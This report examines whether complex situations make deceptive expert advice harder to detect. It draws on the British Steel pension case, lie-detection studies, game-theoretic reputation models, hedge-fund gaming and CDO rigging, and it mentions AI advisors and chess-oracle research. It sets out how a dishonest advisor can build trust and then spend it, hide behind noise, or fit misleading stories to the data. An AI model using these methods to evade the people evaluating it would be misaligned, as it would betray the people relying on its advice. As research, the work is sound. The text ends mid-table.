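# Does a complex situation make deceptive expert advice harder to detect?

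## What deceptive advice is, and three ways a situation can be complex

In this report, an *advisor* is a person or AI system that recommends a choice and knows more about it than the *advisee*, the person who receives the advice and decides. Advice is deceptive when the advisor uses it to serve a hidden goal at the advisee's expense. Financial advisers, doctors, lawyers and mechanics are all in a position to give such advice, and so are the AI systems that people now also consult. One open question is whether people notice deceptive advice less often when the facts are unclear, there are many options or the results are erratic.

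### A pension transfer

In 2017 the steelmaker Tata Steel UK, which was in financial difficulty, separated from its workers' pension scheme. The scheme guaranteed members an income in retirement, but many could give up that guarantee and move their money into investments. Anyone whose pension was worth more than £30,000 had to take regulated advice first. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), 7,834 members transferred out a total of £2.8 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial advisers, had told them to assume that a transfer would not suit most clients. It later judged the advice unsuitable in 47% of the cases it reviewed.

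According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2026), one of the advisers, Darren Reynolds, persuaded clients to leave the scheme when he knew it was against their interests. He also falsified application forms, misled some clients about exit fees, and took £1,014,976 in prohibited commission through companies connected to him. Another adviser, Geoffrey Armin, advised 183 members of the scheme, 174 of whom transferred on his recommendation. The FCA found that Armin was seriously incompetent and routinely failed to gather the information he needed to judge whether a transfer made sense, but its announcement of his ban contains no finding of dishonesty. A steelworker would have heard much the same recommendation from either man.

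On those findings, Armin's error was honest, though it was a serious one for which he was well paid. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme*, a summary of its enforcement work, likewise attributes most of the misconduct to a lack of competence, and only the more serious cases to recklessness or dishonesty.

Open persuasion also differs from deception. Most of the advisers earned a fee only if the client transferred, which gave them a reason to push for it. An adviser who disclosed the fee and still argued for the transfer would be persuading, perhaps badly, but the client would know what the adviser was doing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use this awareness to distinguish persuasion from manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. People being persuaded are generally aware that someone is trying to change their minds, while people being manipulated may not be. They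 also separate incentive from intent, since an adviser can have a reason to mislead and never act on it. They define an AI system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which makes no claim about an inner life.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and raises difficulties for all of them. For instance, if manipulation has to be covert, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because they are obvious to their targets. Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a study of detection, since obvious pressure is easy to detect. This report uses *manipulation* to mean steering an advisee toward a goal the advisor hides, by distorting, withholding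 or arranging information. This is close to the philosopher Claudia Mills's view that a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Fraud is a narrower, legal category. In English law it covers false representation, failure to disclose and abuse of position. Much manipulation, such as a slanted but accurate comparison of two products, would be hard to prosecute under any of these.

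### Two things to detect

Psychologists call the monitoring of other people's reliability and motives *epistemic vigilance*. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of vigilance in language models, traces this usage to work by Sperber and colleagues in 2010. Reliability and good motives do not always occur together, so an advisee has two tasks. *Spotting bad advice* means recognising that a particular recommendation is harmful, whatever the reason for it. *Identifying a dishonest advisor* means recognising that the advisor is working against the advisee rather than making honest mistakes.

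A steelworker who knew the FCA's rule of thumb could have turned down both Reynolds and Armin without knowing which of them was lying. Someone had to trace the commission to identify Reynolds as dishonest. The tribunal that heard his case found that before August 2016, seventeen months into the misconduct, even the regulator, the FCA, had no information from which it could reasonably have inferred dishonesty. Conversely, a client may rightly sense that an advisor is self-serving and still follow a ruinous recommendation. The client may also reject a sound one, because a dishonest advisor has every reason to give good advice most of the time. In one chess experiment, a player won while trusting the wrong advisor.

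The tasks also bias each other. Researchers at Boston College told 1,181 participants exactly how accurate each claim was, but participants still classified more claims as false when they thought the source meant to deceive. The influence seems to run the other way too. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses of the cues people use, reports that people who seem incompetent also tend to be judged deceptive (a correlation of .59).

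### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose an advisee meets 100 dishonest advisors and 100 honest ones and has to say which are which. Flagging a dishonest advisor is a *hit*. Flagging an honest one is a *false alarm*. Signal detection theory, a standard statistical treatment of such judgments, assumes that each advisor leaves an impression of greater or lesser dishonesty, that the impressions from the two groups form overlapping bell curves, and that the advisee flags everyone above some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If the curves have the same width, it follows from the two rates:

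d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means performance is no better than guessing. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Advisee | Hits (of 100 dishonest) | False alarms (of 100 honest) | Judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 31 | 7 | 62% | 1.0 |
| Even-handed | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 |
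| Suspicious | 93 | 69 | 62% | 1.0 |
| Suspicious and confused | 75 | 57 | 59% | 0.5 |

The advisees with a d′ of 1.0 are equally good at telling honest from dishonest advisors and differ only in how readily they accuse. The confused advisee catches more dishonest advisors than the even-handed one but has half the sensitivity, because the confused advisee also accuses 57 honest advisors. An experiment that counted only hits would wrongly rank the confused advisee above the even-handed one.

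Accusations are less accurate when dishonest advisors are rare. If 5 advisors in every 100 are dishonest, the even-handed advisee accuses three or four of them and about 29 honest ones, so roughly one accusation in ten is right.

### How well people detect lies

The best-known estimate of how well people detect lies comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people with no training or aids watched or listened to 16 strangers, each for under a minute, and said who was lying. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Mean d′, a measure of how well they told lies from truths, was 0.24.

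Results varied little between studies, and most of the variation was in how suspicious the judges were. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also recognised fewer truths (r = −.53). Demeanour helped judges less than content did, as people who watched silent video did worse than people who only read a transcript.

The 54% figure is a baseline for judging a stranger by words and manner alone. I think it carries over only partly to advice, because the judges could not check facts, see how things turned out or come back the next week with questions, but someone receiving advice often can.

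Later work has disagreed about why people tend to believe what they are told. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, holds that honesty is the default when people communicate. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) describes his truth-default theory, in which people passively presume that they are hearing the truth and conclude otherwise only when something triggers it. On the rival adaptive lie detector account, people weigh whatever information seems diagnostic, and they use the same process whether they end up at "lie" or "truth". If Levine is right, a complex situation protects a dishonest advisor when it hides the triggers. On the adaptive account, it does so by making each piece of evidence less diagnostic.

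*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the meta-analysis from a truth-default perspective and discusses its even split of lies and truths. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo counted, exactly half the messages were lies. If only 5% of the messages were lies, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give about 60% correct, even though the judges would be no better at telling lies from truths. The percentage correct is therefore a poor way to compare a laboratory with a market in which most advisors are honest.

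### Credence goods, ambiguity, branching and volatility

Advice is also a *credence good*, a kind of good that economists have studied since Darby and Karni described it in 1973. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) define it as a good or service whose quality the buyer often cannot verify even after consuming it. Only the seller can see what the buyer needs. For example, a motorist whose car runs again does not know whether it needed the new part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* notes that some economists instead apply the term to goods where buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, such as electricity from a low-emissions source. Pension advice fits the first sense well. Someone who transferred their pension at fifty may wait decades for the outcome, and even then will not know how they would have done by staying, because that depends on the choices they would have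 made.

Credence goods exist in simple situations too. *Situational complexity* is a separate matter, and covers three properties of a decision.

*Ambiguity* means that the available facts fit several incompatible readings, so no answer is plainly right. Researchers can measure it by giving independent experts the same file and counting disagreements. If a share p of the experts recommend a transfer, the chance that two randomly chosen experts disagree is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 when nine in ten agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. The British Steel files give a rough real-world estimate. The National Audit Office reports that in 32% of transfers, the FCA could not tell whether the advice was unsuitable. That figure probably overstates the ambiguity, because nobody can judge a file if the adviser never collected the client's details.

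*Branching* is the number of options and follow-on consequences that someone would have to examine to check a recommendation. With b plausible options at each step and d steps to look ahead, there are b^d paths. Three options over four steps make 81, and five over six make 15,625. b is larger for a novice, who cannot dismiss most options at a glance as an expert does. A steelworker could join a successor scheme with smaller future increases, fall into a national protection fund that typically pays somewhat less, or transfer out. Transferring out led to further choices about investments, charges and when to draw the money.

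*Volatility* is how much outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice, or how fast the right answer changes. The natural measure compares the variance of outcomes under honest advice with the damage that dishonest advice does. If a dishonest advisor costs a saver two percentage points a year, and the yearly returns of honest portfolios have a standard deviation of fifteen points, the gap is 0.13 standard deviations. A saver judging by one year's return therefore has a d′ of 0.13, about half that of someone guessing whether a stranger on tape is lying. Theorists have also proved that noise can protect a dishonest advisor.

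### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that the advisee's sensitivity to deception falls as ambiguity, branching or volatility rises, if the advisor, the advisee and the stakes stay the same. Ambiguity makes a self-serving recommendation defensible, branching leaves more of the recommendation unchecked, and volatility provides an innocent explanation if it goes wrong. The hypothesis is easier to test for identifying a dishonest advisor than for spotting bad advice. An advisor either is or is not hiding a goal, but where experts disagree about what good advice is, there is no firm standard for scoring the advisee.

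One rival view predicts that complexity makes deception easier to detect, because a liar has more statements to keep consistent and so more chances to slip. Two findings give this some support. In the experiments reported in *The Source of the Truth Bias*, people were more willing to believe statements that seemed internally consistent, and Bond and DePaulo found unplanned lies somewhat easier to detect than planned ones. Complexity might therefore help an advisee who keeps asking unexpected questions. But the argument assumes that the deception consists of many statements, and an advisor can also deceive by leaving out a single fact, such as an exit fee.

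Another possibility is that in complex situations honest advisors make more mistakes and advisees become warier of everyone, so hits and false alarms rise together while d′ stays roughly the same. Deception is then no harder to detect, but honest advisors lose their clients' trust. This explanation is worth taking seriously because people readily mistake incompetence for deceit, and because lie-detection studies differ mainly in the judges' threshold. Only an experiment that includes honest, fallible advisors can distinguish it from the main hypothesis.

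The last rival explanation is that detection gets harder because of *verification cost* or the *skill gap*, not complexity. Verification cost is the time, skill and money an advisee needs to check a recommendation independently. The skill gap is the difference in ability between advisor and advisee at the task. Complexity often raises verification cost, but not always. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve may take only a minute to check. Reynolds's commission was a simple fact, but his clients had no practical way of finding it. If this explanation is right, making advice easier to check would protect advisees even when the decision itself stays just as complex. The steelworkers' case cannot settle the point, because they faced a highly complex product, little experience of pensions or advisers, and a first deadline in December 2017 all at the same time.

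## Theory: how volatile outcomes protect a dishonest advisor

An advisee who cannot judge a recommendation can still look at how the advisor's earlier ones turned out. Economists and game theorists have studied when this record exposes a dishonest advisor. Often it does not, partly because a dishonest advisor can give honest advice for a while, and partly because honest advice can also turn out badly.

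### The door game

A dishonest advisor can stay hidden even when luck plays no part. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) show this with a small game in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, which proposes training AI systems to give good and bad chess advice. An advisee faces many closed doors and must open two, one after the other. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. Before each choice, an advisor who knows what is behind every door suggests a door to open. An honest advisor wants the advisee to do well, and a dishonest one wants the advisee to do badly.

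Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten doors. One hides a great prize worth 100, another hides a small prize worth 10, and the rest are empty. An honest advisor suggests the door with the great prize. The advisee opens it, trusts the second suggestion as well, and leaves with 110. A dishonest advisor could earn the same trust only by giving away the 100, and could then use that trust only to keep the advisee from the prize worth 10. The dishonest advisor does better by suggesting an empty door first. The advisee then ignores the second suggestion and picks one of the nine remaining doors at random, which is worth about 12 on average.

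Game theorists call this a *separating equilibrium*, in which each kind of advisor does what suits it best and the advisee can tell them apart by their behaviour. It requires the advisee to follow the first suggestion, which is worthwhile with ten doors if the advisor has more than a one in ten chance of being honest.

In the second version, one door hides a trap. It does harm only if the advisee opens that door second, in which case the advisee loses, say, 1,000, much more than the great prize is worth. A dishonest advisor is now willing to let the advisee win the 100, because the trust this earns can lead the advisee to lose ten times as much. A dishonest advisor will copy whatever an honest one does to earn trust in the first round. No separating equilibrium exists, and the two kinds of advisor *pool*, meaning that they behave alike and the advisee cannot tell them apart.

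Suppose an advisee is initially 80% sure that the advisor is honest. If dishonest advisors always copy honest ones, finding the great prize leaves that figure at 80%. Following the second suggestion is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192 on average, while opening one of the other nine doors at random is worth −110. The advisee should therefore ignore the second suggestion, even though the advisor is probably honest and the first suggestion led to the great prize. If advisees always ignored the second suggestion, dishonest advisors would have no reason to copy honest ones, so they may copy only some of the time, but finding the great prize still wouldn't prove that the advisor is honest.

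The trap changes the stakes but not the difficulty of the choice. Five years of looking after a client's small savings account well is weak evidence that a financial adviser is honest if the adviser will manage the client's whole pension next.

### Building credibility and spending it

Economist Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies the same problem over longer relationships. In its models, one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge reliability only from the other's actions. An advisor becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even an advisor whose interests oppose the advisee's therefore benefits from honesty, until using that credibility to deceive becomes more beneficial.

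If the advisor always knows the truth and the advisee later learns it too, the advisor can profit from lying only once. An honest advisor would never be wrong, so a single false statement exposes a dishonest one. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) instead made the advisor's private information noisy. They had in mind company insiders and market gurus, who can move a share price with an announcement and profit from the movement. When even an honest guru is sometimes wrong, a false announcement might be an honest error. They showed that an opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

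Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how the noise works. Let λ be the advisee's belief that the advisor is honest, γ the chance that the advisor's private information is right, and w the chance that a dishonest advisor's forecast turns out wrong. After a wrong forecast, the belief becomes

λ(1 − γ) / [λ(1 − γ) + (1 − λ)w]

Suppose an advisee is 80% confident that an advisor is honest, and a dishonest advisor would lie half the time and so be wrong half the time. If honest advisors are never wrong, one wrong forecast reduces that confidence to zero. If they are right 90% of the time, it falls to 44%, and if they are right 60% of the time, it falls only to 76%. In that last case, one correct forecast then raises it to about 79%. As long as honest advisors are sometimes wrong, no finite run of errors reduces the confidence to zero. Benabou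 and Laroque concluded that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary where truthfulness is hard to verify. These restrictions would limit what a dishonest advisor can gain, without anyone having to detect the lie.

Both models assume that honest advisors tell the truth, as Morris (2001) points out in *Political Correctness*. In Morris's own two-period model, they may not. A dishonest advisor always pushes in one direction, like a broker trying to unload surplus stock. Anyone who recommends buying looks a little more like that broker, even if the stock then does well. An honest advisor who wants the client to listen next year therefore has a reason to keep quiet about a good stock this year. If this concern for reputation is strong enough, honest and dishonest advisors end up saying the same things and the client learns nothing from either. But suspicion also restrains the dishonest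 advisor and helps the client learn whom to trust. Morris found that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from losing honest advice, depending on the model's parameters.

In all three models, each period brings a new question. A pension transfer is closer to a single question on which evidence slowly accumulates. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) analyses that case. An advisor who never changes a recommendation may look biased, and one who changes it may look ignorant. In the model, an advisee with no other information should follow the advice anyway, because it is still the best guide available. An advisee with some private evidence may reasonably reject the advice, whether or not it has changed. In the laboratory version, advisors drew balls from a hidden pot and recommended a guess about the pot's colour. Participants with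 no evidence of their own followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They followed it less often when it changed, and also when it had stayed the same for many rounds. Noise therefore also led participants to doubt some honest advisors.

### How long detection takes

A forecast that is wrong shifts the advisee's belief a little, so the next thing to work out is how many forecasts it takes to be reasonably sure. Suppose a fraction p of an honest advisor's recommendations turn out well, and a smaller fraction q of a dishonest one's. The average evidence that each of the dishonest advisor's recommendations gives against them is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

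KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

An advisee who starts from even odds needs roughly ln(20)/KL recommendations before the odds of dishonesty reach 20 to 1. The table gives this number for an advisor who lowers the rate of good recommendations by ten percentage points. The last column is for a population in which only one advisor in twenty is dishonest, so the advisee needs more recommendations to reach the same odds.

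| Honest advisor right | Dishonest advisor right | Recommendations needed, from even odds | Recommendations needed, if 1 advisor in 20 is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 18 | 35 |
| 90% | 80% | 67 | 134 |
| 60% | 50% | 147 | 291 |

The dishonest advisor does the same damage per recommendation in every row, but honest advice fails at different rates. Where honest advice almost never fails, the extra failures stand out, and the dishonest advisor gives about two more bad recommendations than an honest one would before the even-odds threshold. In the last row, the dishonest advisor gives about fifteen more.

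A patient advisor can do even more harm. Someone who lowers the success rate from 90% to 85%, rather than to 80%, lasts for about 245 recommendations instead of 67. Each recommendation does half the damage, but the total number of extra bad recommendations rises from seven to twelve.

These are averages for an ideal advisee, who knows both success rates, sees every result and can treat the results as independent. Few clients meet these conditions even approximately. A steelworker, for example, transfers a pension once, so only someone with access to many clients' files could use the table.

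For investments, the damage is usually a lower return and not a simple failure. If honest portfolios have a known average return, the number of years needed to detect a shortfall is about

n ≈ [(z_α + z_β)σ/δ]²

Here δ is the yearly loss that the advisor causes and σ is the standard deviation of yearly returns. The two z values depend on the error rates the advisee will accept. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a hit rate of 80%, they are 1.64 and 0.84. An advisor who costs the advisee 2% a year then takes about 39 years to detect if the standard deviation is 5%. If it is 15%, which is more typical for shares, detection takes about 348 years.

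Checking the account more often doesn't shorten the wait. Monthly returns give twelve times as many observations, but the loss is smaller relative to the variation over a month than over a year, so the wait is still 348 years. Sensitivity grows only with the square root of time. After n years, d′ is δ√n/σ, so at 15% volatility it takes four years to double the 0.13 that one year's return gives.

### A record that hides its risk

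Besides using volatility that already exists to hide dishonesty, a fund manager can arrange the risk so that almost none of it appears in the track record. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proved that a manager with no skill can match the returns of any skilled manager for years without knowing how that manager makes money.

Suppose the skilled manager beats government bonds by 10% every year. The imitator takes $100 from investors and sells 110 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 if a share index is below a certain level on a certain day. The contracts sell for about 9 cents each and bring in $10, so the imitator now holds $110. If the index falls that far, the imitator owes the buyers all $110 and the fund is worth nothing. Otherwise, the contracts expire, the money goes into bonds for the rest of the year, and the fund reports a return 10% above the bond rate.

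The imitator chooses the level so that the chance of ruin is at most 9.1% a year, which makes the chance of surviving ten years at least 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. Until ruin occurs, the imitator's record is identical to the skilled manager's, so ten perfect years can multiply the odds that a manager is skilled by at most about 2.6. An investor who applied the formula for investment losses to that record would see a 10% excess return with no variation, and would wrongly conclude that a few years were enough to tell the two apart.

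Many hedge funds charge about 2% of the money they manage plus 20% of returns above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculated that the imitator would expect to earn more than $40 million in fees over ten years on a $100 million fund. A manager who really had the skill would earn more than $80 million.

They then examined four common remedies:

- A *high-water mark* allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. The imitator's fund rises every year until it collapses, so the rule never bites.
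- Postponing the bonus for ten years does little for a patient imitator. The fund will probably have collapsed by then, but if it survives it has grown to $352 million and the bonus is $43.3 million. Allowing for the chance of collapse, that is worth about $17 million on average, on top of the yearly management fees. (Foster and Young call the $43.3 million the expected bonus, but their formula leaves out the chance of collapse.)
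- Making managers invest their own money in the fund leaves the imitator's expected wealth in the same proportion to a skilled manager's as before. Managers can also cancel out their stake with trades elsewhere.
- Penalties for poor returns work only if managers set money aside to pay them. A skilled manager could have invested that money profitably, so a penalty large enough to deter every imitator who is indifferent to risk also drives away the skilled.

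The published version of this work, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), concludes that postponing bonuses and taking them back after losses will not end the gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. An investor who saw the 110 contracts would not need ten years of returns to detect the gaming.

The proof assumes that the manager can sell such contracts in the market and that investors see only the returns. It holds whether or not the manager is dishonest. Foster and Young point out that some managers may sincerely believe they can outsmart the market, and that investors lose their money either way. A collapse therefore shows that the strategy was bad, but not that the manager was dishonest.

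### Forecast tests that an ignorant expert can pass

Perhaps the advisee should ask for probabilities, which can be compared with events and are a more demanding test than results. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other probabilities they use. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random, because otherwise there will always be some sequence of events on which they do badly. Randomizing lets them bring the stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as they like, whatever happens.

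*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives an example in which the test only checks whether an expert's average forecast matches the overall frequency of an event, such as the share price rising. An ignorant expert can pass by looking only at past errors. The expert forecasts 50% on the first day. After that, the expert forecasts 0% if the forecasts so far have been too high on average, and 100% if they have been too low. The sum of the forecasts is then always half an event above or below the number of times the event has happened, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency.

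That test is weak, but Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant expert can also pass any other test that meets two conditions. The test is unlikely to fail an expert who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are, and it judges the expert only on forecasts already made and events already seen. For every such test, an ignorant expert can choose forecasts at random in a way that passes with almost the same probability as an informed expert, however the events turn out and however much data the test uses.

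The theorem assumes that the expert knows the test in advance and that the tester makes no assumptions about how events come about, so any pattern might be the true one. It proves only that a suitable strategy exists, without giving a stockbroker one to use.

Changing what the expert must disclose can reverse the result. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that rarely fails a truthful expert and that no ignorant expert can be sure of passing. As they explain in the 2008 paper, tests of this kind require the expert to give a complete theory at the outset, including what they would forecast after events that have not happened. A client could do something roughly similar by asking an advisor to write down now what they would recommend if, say, interest rates doubled or shares halved. The advisor would then have less room to adapt their advice to events,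 although a few written answers fall far short of the complete theory that the proof requires.

Knowing something about the world also helps a tester detect a false expert. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2006) found that a false expert can keep a reputation for any fixed number of periods if the tester must take every possible theory seriously. But even a limited record can expose the expert if the tester rules out some theories, and the required restriction is mild. At the extreme, a tester who knew that the events were like repeated tosses of one biased coin could learn the bias from the data and would not need the expert.

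These theorems are about experts who pretend to know things, which is a narrower form of dishonesty than working against a client, but they distinguish two effects of volatility. Random variation slows detection, though an advisee who knows how honest results are distributed can still detect dishonesty by waiting for more results. If the right answer can also change in ways the advisee cannot describe in advance, waiting may not help.

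### Where the protection runs out

The time needed to detect an investment shortfall depends on the square of σ/δ, so it falls quickly as the harm grows. At 15% volatility, it takes about 14 years to detect an advisor who costs the client 10% a year, and three and a half years to detect one who costs the client 20%. Volatility therefore protects an advisor who steadily drains an account much better than one who steals outright.

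The client can also shorten the wait by comparing the portfolio with an index that rises and falls with it. The 348-year figure assumes that the client compares each year's return with a fixed average, but comparing it with the index's return cancels most of the variation. If the difference between the two returns varies by only 2% a year, the client can detect the 2% loss in about six years. Index comparisons are common and cheap, so the longest waits apply mainly to unusual investments that have no suitable index.

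Long records help detect an advisor who keeps cheating at the same rate, and even Foster and Young's imitator. If the imitator's chance of ruin is 9.1% a year, an unbroken run of 10% excess returns favours skill over imitation by at least 20 to 1 after about 32 years. An imitator who can produce the same returns with a lower chance of ruin can last longer. Pooling records across clients is faster, since 100 clients with unrelated investments supply 348 client-years of returns in about three and a half years. But pooling doesn't help if the clients' money is all in one fund, because their returns then depend on the same luck.

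Finally, returns that are too steady can expose a dishonest advisor. It takes only a few years to show that returns vary too little, but centuries to show that an average return is 2% too low. Suppose a manager claims to hold shares whose returns vary by 15% a year, but reports ten annual returns that vary by only 3%. If returns follow a bell curve, that would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 decades. Bernard Madoff's reported returns were suspicious for this reason. A careful imitator can avoid this mistake by using Foster and Young's method on top of an ordinary share portfolio, so that the reported returns rise and fall with the market until the year the fund collapses.

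## Theory: how ambiguity and branching hide bad advice

A client has to interpret an advisor's track record, and the advisor is usually there to suggest an interpretation. If the record is ambiguous, the advisor has several interpretations to choose from. Branching makes a bad choice harder to spot because it creates more options than anyone has time to check.

### Choosing a story to fit the facts

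Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study an advisor who cannot hide or change the facts and can only interpret them. An interpretation, which they call a model, specifies how probable the facts would be if a claim were true and if it were false. The advisee compares the advisor's model with a default one and adopts the one that *fits* better, meaning it makes the observed facts more probable overall. The advisee then applies Bayes' rule as if that model were correct.

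Suppose a client thinks a fund is equally likely to be good or poor. A good fund beats the market in 70% of years and a poor one in 40%. This fund trailed the market for four years, then beat it for two. The client reads the record by counting all six years equally. Under this reading, the chance of exactly this record is 0.4% for a good fund and 2.1% for a poor one. The average of the two, 1.2%, measures how well the reading fits the record. The client's confidence that the fund is good then falls from 50% to 16%.

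An adviser who earns commission on the fund offers a different story, in which a new manager took over after the fourth year, the old one was bound to trail the market, and only the last two years count. Under this story, the record had a 49% chance of occurring if the fund is good and a 16% chance if it is poor, so the fit is 32.5%, 26 times that of the client's reading. The client adopts the story and becomes 75% confident that the fund is good, although the adviser has not misstated any returns.

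Bayes' rule also limits what the adviser can achieve. The client's new belief is the old belief, times the chance of the facts if the fund is good, divided by the fit of the adopted story. That chance cannot exceed 1, and the story must fit at least as well as the client's own reading. Therefore

highest possible belief = old belief / fit of the client's own reading

or 100%, if the formula gives more than that. If the client's own reading had made the facts 80% likely, no story could raise a belief of 50% above 62.5%. With a fit of 1.2% there is no ceiling at all. A story in which good funds always produce exactly this record, and poor funds never do, has a fit of 50% and would make the client certain.

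More data can make it easier for an adviser to mislead. If each year has two possible outcomes, six years of results can form 64 patterns. An honest explanation that allows for luck gives any one of these patterns a low probability, so a story tailored to the observed results easily fits them better. A long record exposes a dishonest adviser only if the person being advised sticks to a sound method of interpreting it.

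A story that fits the record closely also limits how far the adviser can move the client's belief. Under the story that fits perfectly, this record was bound to happen whether the fund was good or poor, so it is no evidence either way and the client's belief stays at 50%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that better-fitting models generally move beliefs less, and that competition pushes persuaders towards such models. A client who listens to several rival advisers may therefore learn nothing from the data.

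An honest second opinion doesn't reliably help either. An honest adviser who said that all six years count would be offering the 1.2% reading against the 32.5% one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a wrong model often beats the true one because it fits the data better.

The advisee in this theory is rather naive and never asks whether the advisor made up the story after seeing the facts. But asking for the story in advance is not enough if the advisor may offer more than one. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a persuader who supplies several interpretations without knowing what the other person will observe. Suppose a client is 60% sure that a fund is good and believes that any fund is equally likely to rise or fall next year. The advisor tells one story in which good funds rise and poor ones fall, and another in which good funds fall at first, because they buy unpopular shares early,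 while poor ones rise. If the fund rises, the first story fits better than the client's own view, because it gave a rise a 60% chance rather than 50%. If the fund falls, the second story fits better for the same reason. Either way, the client becomes certain that the fund is good.

*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) considers a stricter advisee, who accepts a model only if it gives the right overall frequency for each kind of news. This advisee would reject both stories, because each gives a 60% chance to something that happens half the time. A simpler precaution is to ask beforehand which result would count against the fund. Experimenters have since tested how far people judge stories by their fit.

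Finding a misleading story that fits the facts also takes effort. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats producing persuasive messages as a computational problem and argues that the difficulty of this problem helps determine when persuasion happens. Complexity can therefore make things harder for the advisor as well as the advisee, although hiding a bad choice among many others can take much less work than finding such a story.

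### Bad loans in plain view

A *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO) is an investment that pools many loans and pays some investors before others. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million unless the borrower defaults, and sells the right to the first $80 million they pay. If the default rate is 10%, the buyer of this *senior* share has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving under $80 million. If the buyer assumes that rate but the bank secretly knows it is 15%, the buyer overvalues the whole pool by $5 million but the senior share by only about $150,000. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a CDO can therefore protect buyers when the seller knows more than they do.

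In DeMarzo's model, the seller offers a single CDO. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, found that the protection can disappear when a bank sells many CDOs at once, because it can then choose which loans go into each one. In their model, loans come in classes, such as mortgages made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are *lemons*, in which every loan defaults, while loans in the other classes default half the time. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many there are.

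As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 classes, 200 of them lemons. Each CDO holds 400 loans from 400 different classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 of them default. With no lemons, a CDO would average 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 10, and would fail about 0.1% of the time. If the bank assigns loans at random, each CDO gets about eight lemons and fails about 0.4% of the time. If the bank puts 60 lemons into one CDO, that CDO averages 230 defaults and fails about half the time. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which most voters choose at random, so a small bloc voting together can swing the result.

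The bank's assignment of loans to CDOs is public, so anyone can draw a dot for each class and each CDO, and a line wherever a CDO contains a loan from a class. This is a *bipartite graph*, meaning that lines run only between classes and CDOs. Random assignment spreads the lines evenly. A bank that loads its lemons into a few dozen CDOs creates a *planted dense subgraph*, a group of classes and a group of CDOs with far more lines between them than chance would produce. A buyer who finds such a cluster has good reason to suspect tampering, even without knowing which classes are lemons.

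A buyer with unlimited computing power could test every group of 200 classes, but there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ such groups. Sometimes the buyer can compare pairs of CDOs instead. With 1,000 CDOs there are about 500,000 pairs, and a computer can quickly count the classes each pair shares. Two honest CDOs share 16 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, while two rigged ones share about 30, so a few dozen rigged CDOs would stand out. But if 500 classes are lemons and each rigged CDO still holds 60 of them, a rigged pair shares only about 19, which is within the normal range for an honest pair.

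Arora and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the rigged graph from a random one when the planted cluster is faint enough. An algorithm is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with a shorter version of their paper, points out that this assumption is less standard than the conjecture that P ≠ NP and could be false. It is also stronger, because it requires typical random graphs to be hard to check, not only the worst cases.

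To estimate the cost, Arora and colleagues gave an example in which the seller needs cash and values a dollar's worth of loans at only 90 cents. A tenth of the classes are lemons, but as far as the buyers know, up to a fifth could be. The seller can show confidence by keeping part of what is for sale, but loses money by doing so. The table gives the seller's loss as a share of what the loans would be worth with no lemons.

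| What the seller offers | Seller's loss |
|---|---|
| The loans themselves, without a CDO | 6.23% |
| One CDO | about 1% |
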